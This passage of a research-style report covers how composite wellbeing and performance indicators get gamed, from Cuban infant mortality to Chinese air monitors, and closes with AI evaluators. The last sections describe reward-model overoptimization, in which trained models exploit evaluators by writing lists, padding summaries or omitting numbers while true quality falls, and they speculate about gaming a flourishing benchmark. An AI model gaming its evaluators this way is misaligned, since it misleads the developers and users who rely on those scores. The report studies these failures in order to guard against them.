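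The suspicion concerns babies who die around the time of birth. If a baby dies in the womb after about 22 weeks of pregnancy, doctors record a late fetal death, which does not count towards infant mortality. If a baby is born alive and dies within a week, they record an early neonatal death, which does count. A doctor can therefore lower the reported infant mortality rate by recording an early neonatal death as a late fetal one.

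Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017), in *Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health*, compared late fetal deaths and early neonatal deaths in Cuba and in European countries that recorded them consistently. The two share many causes, so a country with many of one usually has many of the other. In 2004 the European countries had between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every early neonatal death, while Cuba had about six. Cuba reported fewer early neonatal deaths per birth than Germany or the Netherlands, but its late fetal death rate was about twice the highest rate in the European sample.

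To estimate the true figures, Gonzalez and Gilleskie assumed that Cuba's total for the two kinds of death was correct, since a doctor can report that a baby died around birth without deciding whether it was ever alive outside the womb. They then divided the total in a more plausible ratio. Their preferred model predicted this ratio from conditions such as birth weights, abortion rates and anaemia among pregnant women, and arrived at 1.37. This meant moving about 550 deaths:

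| Cuba, 2004 | Reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Late fetal deaths | 1,675 | 1,125 |
| Early neonatal deaths | 271 | 820 |
| All infant deaths | 736 | 1,285 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 5.8 | 10.1 |

The adjusted rate is uncertain because the model used only 22 countries and explained about a fifth of the differences between them. But even the highest European ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths, 3.03, would give Cuba an infant mortality rate of 7.5, 29% above the official one. The case for undercounting therefore depends less on the model than on the assumption that Cuba's true ratio was within the European range. Cuba's reported ratio of six looks even more unusual compared with Latin America as a whole, which had slightly fewer late fetal deaths than early neonatal ones.

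Gonzalez and Gilleskie considered some innocent explanations. Cuba might have counted late abortions as fetal deaths, but its official definitions did not appear to include them. The ratio was above four in every year from 1996 to 2012, so 2004 was not an unusual year. They acknowledged that they could not tell from the data why the ratio was so high, so they did not prove that anyone misclassified deaths on purpose.

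*Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, a 2018 article by Gilbert Berdine, Vincent Geloso and Benjamin Powell, argued that data manipulation made Cuba's achievements look greater than they were. According to a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Cuban doctors have a motive to manipulate data because they face penalties for missing health targets.

Doctors can also meet such targets without falsifying anything. Geloso, Berdine and Powell report in *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes* that Cuban doctors often press women to have an abortion if the baby is likely to die early, and sometimes perform one without the mother's consent. Doctors may also confine a pregnant woman to a maternity home against her will if they fear her behaviour will endanger the target. These practices can lower the infant mortality rate, but if the rate is meant to indicate how well people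 live, lowering it through forced abortions is gaming it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews by one anthropologist, Katherine Hirschfeld, so it does not establish how common the practices are.

Geloso and his colleagues add that Cuba does less well, though still respectably, on measures such as deaths in childbirth. They attribute this to concentrating resources on infant mortality. The difference could come from neglecting work that counts for less, but countries do better on some measures than others for many reasons.

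*The virtues of repression* (2018), a reply to the 2018 article, accepts that Cuba may have manipulated data but notes that other governments do so too, including non-authoritarian ones. It also argues that Cuba's health indicators remain excellent by global standards after the suggested adjustments. This is a reasonable reading of the figures. An infant mortality rate of 10.1 would have been worse than that of every European country in Gonzalez and Gilleskie's sample, but close to Costa Rica's 9.4 and low for Latin America. It would also be about a quarter of Cuba's official rate in 1970, so misclassification could explain only a small part of the decline since then.

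Gonzalez and Gilleskie recommend a measure that includes both infant and late fetal deaths, because moving a death from one category to the other would not change the measure. Cuba looks much worse when late fetal and early neonatal deaths are added together. It had about 15 such deaths per 1,000 births in 2004, compared with an average of 6.6 in the European sample.

### How much a false figure changes an index

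A large error in infant mortality makes little difference to the HDI. If Cuba's true rate was 10.1 and not 5.8, about four more babies in every 1,000 died in infancy. Each would otherwise have lived for about 77 years, so the error would raise average life expectancy by roughly a third of a year and the HDI by less than 0.002. Cuban doctors therefore had almost no reason to misclassify deaths to raise the HDI, but they had good reason to if they had a target for infant mortality itself.

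Exaggerating growth can matter more, because the error builds up. A country that grows by 4% a year for 20 years but reports 5.4% will overstate its income by 31% at the end. If its true scores for health, education and income are all 0.7, this raises its HDI by about 0.013, roughly as much as three extra years of life expectancy would add to Benin's. The HDI uses the logarithm of income, which limits the effect. Someone who wanted to raise the HDI itself would do better to exaggerate several components at once.

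### School enrolment, vaccination and honest mistakes

Rewards can corrupt figures before they reach a national government. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official statistics from African countries with independent household surveys and found that the official figures tended to exaggerate progress. One of the two reasons they identified was that governments misled foreign donors. An aid programme that paid countries for increases in their reported vaccination rates gave health ministries an incentive to overstate the number of vaccinated children.

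Schools also misled governments. When countries stopped charging school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey results. A head teacher who exaggerated the number of pupils got more money. The education ministry may have reported the total in good faith, and an index that used enrolment would have included the error even though nobody intended to game the index.

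Many errors in wellbeing indices have nothing to do with rewards. *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, 2011) studied three sources of error in the HDI: later corrections to the data, changes in the formula, and the cut-offs that sort countries into development categories. It found that up to 34% of countries could be in the wrong category. A country may move up or down a category because its statisticians have finished a new census or because UNDP has changed the formula.

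An inaccurate index has therefore not necessarily been gamed. Gaming should mostly help whoever supplies the data, and it should increase with the reward, as it did with enrolment figures after schools began to receive a grant for each pupil. A single revised figure for one country isn't enough to tell gaming from an honest mistake.

### Composites used to judge local officials

During the Vietnam War, the American military produced an early composite measure of social conditions, the Hamlet Evaluation System. From 1967 it graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets every month on security and development, including health care and schooling. At first, American advisers in each district chose the grades, using 18 indicators. The advisers were also helping to run the programme whose success the grades measured, so a low grade could reflect badly on them.

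By the end of 1967, the system rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked towns and cities across the country in the Tet Offensive. The offensive made the grades look far too optimistic, but it did not prove that advisers had falsified them, since many of the attacks were on cities rather than the hamlets the advisers had graded.

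A revised version asked advisers more factual questions, and a computer graded each hamlet by combining the answers to 169 questions with a formula that the advisers did not know. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2018) describes this version and uses the cut-offs between grades to study the effects of American bombing. Hamlets just above a cut-off resembled those just below it, which suggests that nobody was manipulating scores to reach a higher grade. But hiding the formula would not stop an adviser from giving optimistic answers to every question.

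China's National Civilised City award gives local leaders a more direct reason to game a composite. Since 2005 the Communist Party has awarded the title to cities that do well on a long list of criteria, including public order, clean streets and residents' satisfaction. The title can help officials' careers, and some cities have paid their employees a bonus for winning or keeping it. According to Chinese press reports, some cities have cleared away street vendors before an inspection and given residents model answers to inspectors' questions.

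The treatment of vendors shows how a city can improve its score by making some residents' lives worse. In 2020, when the pandemic had put many people out of work, the party office in charge of the award said it would not count street stalls against cities that year. This suggests the criteria had discouraged cities from tolerating the stalls. But press reports cannot show how common the coaching was, and some cities surely became cleaner and better run in pursuit of the title.

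India's Aspirational Districts Programme began in 2018 and covers just over 100 of the country's poorer districts. The government ranks them every month on 49 indicators, with health and education together making up 60% of the score, and gives extra money to districts that do well. Because the ranking rewards improvement, a district can gain as much from a low starting figure as from a high later one. Districts supplied much of the data themselves, so the government brought in outside organisations to check some of it with surveys. The use of these checks shows that officials recognised the risk of false reporting, but it doesn't show how much false reporting there was.

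### Would a happiness target be manipulated?

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argued in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007) that governments should not try to maximise a national happiness score. They accepted that surveys can measure happiness well enough for research, but argued that the results would become less reliable once they mattered politically. Governments and interest groups would try to influence how statisticians measured happiness, and people would misreport their happiness to get the policies they wanted.

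People who want more public spending in their region might understate how happy they are. Their answers would be hard to check. An auditor can look for a missing sack of potatoes or retest a pupil, but no independent record shows how satisfied someone is with her life.

One reply is that an individual has almost no reason to lie, because her answer hardly affects an average of thousands of answers. This is a good reply if respondents act alone, but a weaker one if officials or campaigners coach a whole town, as some Chinese cities reportedly did. Another reply is that governments manipulate GDP too, and economists still find it useful. Martinez's results support both points, since autocracies exaggerated their growth but reported GDP still tended to rise with the lights. However, he could estimate the exaggeration only because satellites provided an independent measure, and happiness has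 no equivalent.

An independent pollster would reduce the danger. A government that wanted a higher score from Gallup would have to influence the people answering, whereas one that ran its own survey could also change the wording, the sample or the published result. Frey and Stutzer would still object to making happiness the target. They want researchers to use happiness data to find out which political institutions serve people well, and citizens to decide through those institutions what their government should pursue.

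### The UN's search for a measure beyond GDP

In 2024 the UN's member states agreed to develop measures of progress that would complement GDP. The following year the secretary-general appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. In May 2026 the group published *Counting What Counts*, which proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. They include household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, homicide, air pollution and trust in other people. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which many countries already track.

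The group thought that a dashboard would be too complex for public debate, because it cannot show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. It recommended developing a small number of headline figures, but its members could not agree on one and described two possibilities instead.

One is average household income, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lower it for less equal ones. The group left the exact formula open. A simple version would multiply income by (1 − the country's Gini index) ÷ (1 − the reference Gini index), where the index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for extreme inequality. With a reference level of 0.36, an average income of $20,000 would become $21,875 in a country with a Gini index of 0.30, and $16,875 in a country with one of 0.46.

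The other option would start from the same adjusted income and reduce it if a country fell below a benchmark, such as the median, in health, environmental quality or other areas. A country above the health benchmark would gain nothing by exaggerating its life expectancy, while a country just below it could escape a penalty. But both options start from household income, which comes from the national accounts, as GDP does, so exaggerating income would raise the result in any country.

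*Counting What Counts* never directly discusses manipulation. It comes closest when it asks universities, campaigners and others to produce their own analyses in areas such as human rights and inequality, where governments "may have real or perceived conflicts of interest". It also asks countries to publish each indicator's source, any changes in method and any breaks in the series. This would help outsiders spot changes in method that improve a country's results, such as the revision that accounted for part of India's rise in Doing Business.

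Another of its recommendations could make gaming easier. Four of the 31 indicators currently come from surveys that governments do not run. Gallup supplies life satisfaction and loneliness, and the World Values Survey, an international research project, supplies trust in other people and confidence in the civil service. The group wants countries to lead more surveys on all four. There are good reasons for this, since a private company could change its questions or stop asking them, and many countries have no recent World Values Survey data. But governments would then be collecting data on how satisfied people are with life under their rule. Keeping some independent surveys would provide a check on the official ones.

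The risk of gaming will depend on what the UN does with the results. The expert group expects comparisons between countries to "create incentives for improvement", which was also the purpose of Doing Business. The group also wants international lenders to consider the new measures when they assess countries' debts and decide who can borrow on favourable terms. United Nations University's *The UN Beyond GDP Intergovernmental Process* (2026) attributes much of the project's political momentum to efforts to reform development finance. Bizikova and Adhikari, reviewing reactions to the group's proposals, note that some supporters object to the influence of GDP-based measures on credit ratings, borrowing costs and access to cheap loans.

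In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a related index, the Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, to make the distribution of development finance fairer, particularly for small island states. According to Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, a later international agreement, the Compromiso de Sevilla, invited lenders to consider using it.

Linking wellbeing measures to aid could give governments a reason to make their countries look worse. A finance minister seeking a cheap loan may prefer to report hardship, even if a president seeking re-election wants to report rising incomes and satisfied citizens. Martinez found signs of this in GDP figures. The gap between reported growth and the growth suggested by night lights widened after countries became ineligible for foreign aid. Checks that look only for exaggerated success would miss governments that overstate their poverty.

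In September 2026, governments and other contributors to the talks were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single composite. A paper summarising the talks that month said the new measures could, over time, help inform decisions about development finance (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

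## Which safeguards have made gaming harder?

The safeguard with the best evidence is to take measurement away from the people under review. When China automated its air-quality monitors, reported pollution jumped, revealing that many cities had been understating it. The case for secret formulas and random weights comes mostly from economic models. Replacing a composite with a dashboard of separate figures removes an obvious target, but newspapers and officials often turn the figures back into a ranking.

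### Redesigning the measures

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) proposes four main ways to stop people from manipulating measures. Designers can use several different measures, keep the measures secret, leave part of the formula to chance, or choose the measures after the work is done. He supports these proposals with reasoning and examples but doesn't test how much gaming any of them prevents.

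Like Holmstrom and Milgrom, Manheim expects people to neglect whatever doesn't count, so he favours using several measures. Even a crude measure, such as the time pupils spend in art classes, would reduce the pressure to cut those classes. But he warns that testing more subjects takes up more teaching time and does nothing to stop pupils from cheating. Designers also have to work out how people could game each new measure. The Chicago cheating cases support his warning about cheating, since staff who altered one section of the exam often altered the others.

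When evaluators choose the measures after the period being assessed, gaming any one component is risky because they may decide not to count it. England did something similar when it dropped the computer driving licence from its school performance tables, though the change also disrupted schools that had already begun teaching the course.

A bigger danger is that evaluators may misuse this freedom, as World Bank staff tried to do when they looked for a change in method that would raise China's rank. To limit this, Manheim suggests publishing the full list of possible measures in advance, explaining how the final choice will be made, and leaving that choice to an uninvolved third party.

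He also recommends an easier precaution, imagining how people might game a measure before introducing it. Designers may then write a rule against every trick they think of, which would leave honest staff little room to use their judgement.

Another option is to reward people for reaching a standard rather than for scoring as high as possible. Salespeople with a fixed target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or harass customers once they have met it. But they also have less reason to keep improving, and people just short of the standard still have a reason to cheat. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites an account in which airlines had to record their crews' working hours to show they were below the legal maximum. The airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, which may have left the crews more overworked than before.

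### Keeping the weights secret

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject their exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. In 2004, Bevan and Hood similarly proposed making assessments of English hospitals less predictable.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how some American law schools gamed a composite ranking whose formula was public. The magazine U.S. News gave reputation a weight of 40%, selectivity of admissions 25%, graduates' employment 20% and resources 15%. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their typical admissions test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figure. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would no longer reveal all the important details of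 its method. Ederer and colleagues don't report whether the gaming then declined.

The paper's main contribution is a model of when secrecy should work. In the model, a worker has two tasks and knows which she finds easier, but her employer doesn't. The employer wants a reasonable amount of work on both.

Suppose a hospital manager has 40 hours to divide between shortening waiting times and preventing infections. She achieves 1.2 units of improvement an hour on waiting times and 1 on infections. If the hospital pays her $5 a unit for either, she earns $240 by spending all 40 hours on waiting times and $220 by dividing them equally, so to earn the most she would do nothing about infections.

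Now suppose the hospital announces that it will pay $10 a unit for only one of the tasks, and that it will toss a coin after she has finished to decide which:

| How she spends 40 hours | If waiting times count | If infections count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on waiting times | $480 | $0 | $240 |
| Half on each | $240 | $200 | $220 |

She still earns more on average by working only on waiting times, but she risks earning nothing. If she dislikes risk enough, she will divide her time fairly evenly, and the hospital will get the balance it wants without knowing which task she finds easier.

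Ederer and colleagues prove that some open scheme is better than secrecy unless three conditions hold. The worker must know something about her own strengths that the employer doesn't, she must dislike risk enough to spread her effort, and the employer must value balance highly. Even then, the employer has to pay the worker more to make up for the uncertainty. The advantage of secrecy is clearest when the worker finds one task only slightly easier than the other, since a small risk is then enough to make her do both.

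The model also assumes that the worker can raise her score only by working. If she could falsify the figures for both tasks, as the advisers who graded Vietnamese hamlets could, she would hardly need to know which one counted.

Secrecy tends to become less effective too, because people work out what counts by watching who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secret measures work best when evaluators use them once and then replace them, as examiners do with test questions. A secret formula also makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator. Researchers could show that changes in method explained most of India's rise in the Doing Business rankings only because the World Bank published its scores and methods.

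### Random checks

Random inspections leave the formula public, but people don't know which of their claims an inspector will examine. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses police patrols to explain when it is better to leave people uncertain and when to tell them exactly what to expect.

Suppose ten police officers patrol a 100-mile road, each covering one mile, and the fine for speeding is $200. If drivers don't know where the officers are, speeding on any given mile carries a 10% chance of a fine, for an average cost of $20. A driver who values speeding at $10 a mile will obey the limit on the whole road, but one who values it at $30 a mile will speed everywhere. For the second driver, the police would do better to announce where they are, because that driver would then slow down for the ten patrolled miles.

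The same reasoning applies to exams. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what the questions will be. Pupils who find learning hard may decide that studying the whole syllabus isn't worth the effort, so they will learn more if the teacher tells them exactly what the test requires. Teaching to the test can therefore be best for these pupils, even though it leaves out parts of the subject.

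Random checks deter false reporting only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If auditors check one record in ten and a false record is worth $1,000 to a clinic, the penalty has to be more than $10,000. Soviet managers who falsified their output usually faced nothing worse than a transfer, so occasional inspections would have given them little to fear. Auditors who can't impose large penalties may do better to announce that they will check every record in one important area.

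Auditors could also concentrate their checks in short bursts. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) use a model to show that unpredictable periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime, and they report evidence that supports several of the model's predictions. But that evidence comes from policing, so it doesn't show that random audits protect a composite indicator.

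### Automatic air-quality monitors in China

The evidence for independent measurement is much more direct. Chinese city leaders had environmental targets that affected their chances of promotion, and until about 2013 the cities collected the pollution data themselves. Local officials could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower figure. The central government then connected the monitoring stations to a national system that published readings in real time and flagged stations whose results didn't match those of nearby stations.

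*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings of PM10 (particles no more than 10 micrometres across) from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city joined the automated system. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, so the earlier figures had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

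The air itself had probably not changed. Satellite measurements showed no jump on the dates when cities automated, and the stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before. The higher readings also lasted, so a few unusually dirty days did not cause them. Some of the increase may have come from a new rule that a daily average must include at least 20 hours of readings instead of 12. But that rule closed off one way to game the data, since a city could previously have left out its worst hours.

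The amount of underreporting varied greatly between cities. Greenstone and colleagues estimated it separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant underreporting in 33. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air generally underreported more. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests that the false figures had left people less protected than they wanted to be. But publicity about pollution increased at the same time and may explain some of the rise.

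The new system was expected to cost more than 2 billion yuan. Most of that paid for equipment to measure pollutants the stations had not covered before, so preventing false PM10 reports cost much less.

### How cities influenced the new monitors

Automation made it harder to change a sensor's readings but didn't stop people from interfering with the air reaching it. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) describe officials who sprayed water near monitoring stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when pollution rose.

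In 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run almost 1,500 stations. It chose and paid the firms itself, and it assigned each one cities in several provinces so that none would get too close to local officials. But it didn't stop cities from hiring the same firms for other work.

Before the reform, a city had a 12.5% chance of awarding a contract to the firm that would later monitor it. The reform raised this by 16.6 percentage points. After a city signed such a contract, its stations recorded cleaner air, while satellite measurements showed no change. The authorities also took less action over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station than against firms further away.

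The station readings fell when the satellite readings didn't, and the increase in contracts came only from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. A city might have an innocent reason to hire a firm that already worked there and knew about environmental equipment, but that wouldn't explain either pattern. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in cities that awarded these contracts.

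Measurement therefore has to stay independent after it begins. The payroll records that now support American nursing homes' staffing ratings and the national test that exposed inflated scores in Texas are useful checks only as long as the people under review can't influence them. In China, satellite measurements remained useful because cities couldn't use contracts to influence them.

### The World Bank's replacement for Doing Business

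After closing Doing Business, the World Bank designed a new index, Business Ready, with several safeguards against a repeat of the scandal. *Business Ready 2025* (2025) covers 101 economies and draws on almost 5,000 local experts and surveys of 58,000 firms, an average of about 50 experts and 570 firms per economy. The surveys make it harder for a government to raise its score by changing a law that nobody follows, and hundreds of firms are much harder to influence than a few lawyers.

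The Bank also publishes the detailed data and a package that lets outsiders reproduce the results. This would expose anyone who changed a formula for one country. It wouldn't necessarily expose someone who changed an expert's answer before the calculation began, because outsiders would get the same score from the altered data. This limitation matters because the staff who raised China's rank in 2017 changed individual data points.

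Finally, the Bank no longer combines everything into one score. It gives each economy separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently businesses can operate in practice, along with scores for ten topics. The Bank hoped this would avoid the race for a single rank that had made Doing Business so influential.

Officials in the Philippines soon cited a rank anyway. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes the head of the country's Anti-Red Tape Authority welcoming its position as 53rd out of 101. Alberto's *PHL TO 'DO MORE' AFTER 53RD RANK IN B-READY REPORT* (2026) reports that the finance secretary promised further reforms a month later. The promise may lead to useful changes, and nothing suggests that the government tried to manipulate its scores. But leaving out the total only makes a ranking less official,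 because anyone can still average the three published scores and sort the countries.

The safeguards have made the index complicated. Watson notes in *Can the world’s most successful index get back up the rankings?* that the index's methodology handbook is 704 pages long. Comparisons over time are also difficult for now. The World Bank warns that a country's score may change because of reforms, wider data coverage or improvements to the method, as India's did in Doing Business.

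It is too early to know whether the safeguards work. The 2025 edition was interim, and the Bank planned to publish a full edition covering 164 economies by the end of 2026. *World Bank survey finds a wide gap in business innovation across economies* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Bank has finished the business surveys for all 164. No manipulation scandal has emerged so far, but the Bank took almost three years to acknowledge the one over China's data.

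### What happened when Wales stopped publishing school tables

Some critics of rankings would prefer governments not to publish them, an approach Wales tried with secondary schools. England and Wales had both published tables of schools' exam results since 1992, but in July 2001 the Welsh government announced that it would stop. Pupils in both countries continued to take the same kind of exams, and Welsh local authorities still received the results and discussed them with schools.

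Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared the change in results in Wales with the change at similar English schools, allowing for pupils' earlier test scores, poverty and school spending, among other things. They estimated that ending the tables lowered the average Welsh pupil's results by 1.92 GCSE grades in total, or about one grade in each of two subjects. They also estimated that it reduced the share of pupils with at least five good GCSEs by 3.4 percentage points.

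The losses were largest at schools with many poor or low-achieving pupils. Schools in the top quarter showed no significant effect, perhaps because their reputations were already secure. Ending the tables had no clear effect on segregation between rich and poor pupils, which critics had blamed on the tables.

Findings by Burgess and colleagues suggest that much of the difference between the two countries was real and not due to English schools gaming the tables. Newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good GCSEs, so gaming should have raised that share more than pupils' total grades, but the effects on both were of similar size. However, both figures came from the same exams and included vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs, so a school could have raised both by entering pupils for easy ones. A test with no rewards attached, given in both countries, would have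 been a better check.

New vocational qualifications also arrived in England in 2005 but didn't reach Wales until 2007. The estimated loss in Wales was largest in 2006, at 3.88 grades, and had fallen to 2.03 by 2008, so the new qualifications may explain part of it. They probably don't explain most of it, because vocational qualifications made up only 4.3% of a typical English pupil's points in 2006.

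The study is good evidence that public tables can improve exam results, particularly at weaker schools. It doesn't measure what Welsh pupils may have gained in areas that exams don't cover. Leaving schools to publish their own results was a poor substitute for the tables. Of 17 secondary schools in Cardiff, the five that didn't report their latest results scored significantly below the local average.

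### Would a dashboard be better?

Wales didn't replace a composite with a dashboard, so its experience can't show which of the two is better. The English tables were already a kind of dashboard, since the government published several measures for each school. Newspapers ranked schools by one of these measures, and schools focused most on that one. The same could happen with the UN's proposed dashboard of 31 wellbeing indicators if lenders or journalists single out one of them.

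A dashboard works best against gaming when nobody knows in advance how its readers will weigh the figures. Concentrating on one measure is then risky, as with the coin toss in the hospital example. That protection disappears once the readers become predictable, as English newspapers did. A dashboard may also let a powerful official decide privately which figures matter, whereas people can at least challenge a composite's published weights.

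Separate figures for each group can also correct misleading averages. Suppose 80% of pupils in one region come from well-off families and score 70 on average, while the other 20% are poor and score 50. The region's average is 66. In a second region, well-off pupils score 74 and poor pupils score 54, but 70% of pupils are poor, so the average is only 60. The second region does better with both groups but ranks lower, so a government that used only the averages might reward the wrong region.

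Manheim suggests that organisations could often use measurements for advice instead of rewards. A school might use test results to find its best teachers and ask them to help colleagues who are struggling. Nobody would then lose money by reporting a bad result. But it can be hard to keep the results out of later judgements. Britain developed a phonics check to identify young children who might have trouble learning to read, and it soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

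## What does this record suggest about AI evaluators that score flourishing on many dimensions?

An AI model that scores flourishing on many dimensions produces a composite wellbeing indicator, and the score becomes a target once a developer trains another model to raise it. In experiments with similar evaluators, scores have often kept rising after independent measures of quality stopped improving or began to fall. Adding judges has usually reduced the problem without ending it, and long lists of criteria have created new opportunities for gaming. But developers can test an evaluator cheaply and undo bad training, while governments can seldom do the same with changes to a school system.

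### How a score becomes a training target

The most common learned evaluator is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

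Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to make it more likely to write the kinds of answers that scored well. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even a reward model trained almost perfectly is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

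Developers also have two common ways to score several dimensions. They can build a reward model for each quality and add up the weighted scores, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Or they can give a general-purpose language model a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer, and use the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met. Either way, training on the total will tend to raise whichever components are easiest to raise, as the official with three services did by relabelling records.

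### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores language models on seven dimensions of a good life. Gloo, an American technology company, directed the research. Six of the dimensions come from the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. The seventh, faith and spirituality, draws on research by the Barna Group, which studies religion. The Harvard program's director, Tyler VanderWeele, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing but not as one of its main components.

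Most of the 1,229 questions are multiple-choice. The rest ask for advice, such as how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much. A language model acting as an expert in each dimension answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions about the advice. Advice earns 0.25 points for being actionable and 2 for showing more compassion than a trained professional would, but loses 100 for promoting harmful behaviour. The judge for one dimension can also score answers to questions about another. Advice on retirement savings may count towards relationships if it suggests talking to the family.

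Each dimension has three scores: one for multiple-choice questions, one for advice on its own questions, and one for relevant advice on other questions. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of these three scores, then the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, which did best, and the average for all 28 models tested.

| Dimension | o3 | Average of 28 models |
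|---|---|---|
| Finances | 88 | 81 |
| Character | 87 | 58 |
| Health | 83 | 72 |
| Relationships | 79 | 67 |
| Happiness | 68 | 65 |
| Meaning | 66 | 56 |
| Faith | 43 | 35 |
| Overall | 72 | 60 |

Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not mask weakness in another. It makes little difference to o3's total, which would be 73 under a plain average, but it changes which improvements raise the total most. Ten more points for faith would raise o3's overall score by 2.2, while ten more for finances would raise it by 1.1. Under a plain average, either would add 1.4.

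A developer who wanted a higher score would therefore start with faith. They might simply train the model to bring up religious principles more often, because well over a third of the points available for advice depend on whether the answer refers to the dimension's principles and how many of them it agrees with. Some users would welcome the change, but others would get religious advice they hadn't asked for.

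The models in the table came out before the benchmark, so their developers could not have trained them to do well on it. But Hilliard and colleagues want developers to include wellbeing objectives in training. They had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with those of human experts.

### What happens when training goes too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model trains too hard against a single evaluator. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large reward model's scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one and used the smaller models as targets.

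As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the target score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the change in the gold score followed a simple formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when d is α/2β and disappears when d is twice that. If the gain were largest when choosing the best of 20 answers, it would disappear when choosing the best of about 10,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and its predictions were then accurate for up to 60,000.

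Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of language model and found that the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are weak evidence, and both models were far weaker than today's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

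### Several judges of the same answer

One remedy is an ensemble, in which several reward models score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao's experiment with ensembles of five models, trained on the same data but from different random starting points. In another version, they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

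In that version, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimization in best-of-n sampling. Using the lowest score prevented it, even when choosing among 12,500 answers, and so did subtracting a penalty when the five scores disagreed. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large and made the results noticeably worse.

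Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They trained five base models from scratch and built five reward models on each, so that they could compare ensembles that shared a base model with ensembles that didn't. On one task, summarising Reddit posts, they used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original model's. Summaries chosen by an ensemble built on different base models won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a base model and 85.3% for single reward models.

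But some tricks worked on every reward model in the ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers people had preferred were lists. Training a model to write high-quality summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, presumably because summaries with less information contain fewer mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a model towards answers unlike any in the reward models' training data, where all the reward models may make the same error.

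The same thing happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which tested a group of AI evaluators on school maths problems. The problems have known answers, so the researchers did not need a gold model. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles help if their members are unbiased, but warns that members built on the same base model may share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that looking for answers on which the judges disagree cannot reveal an error that all of them make.

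### Several rewards for different qualities

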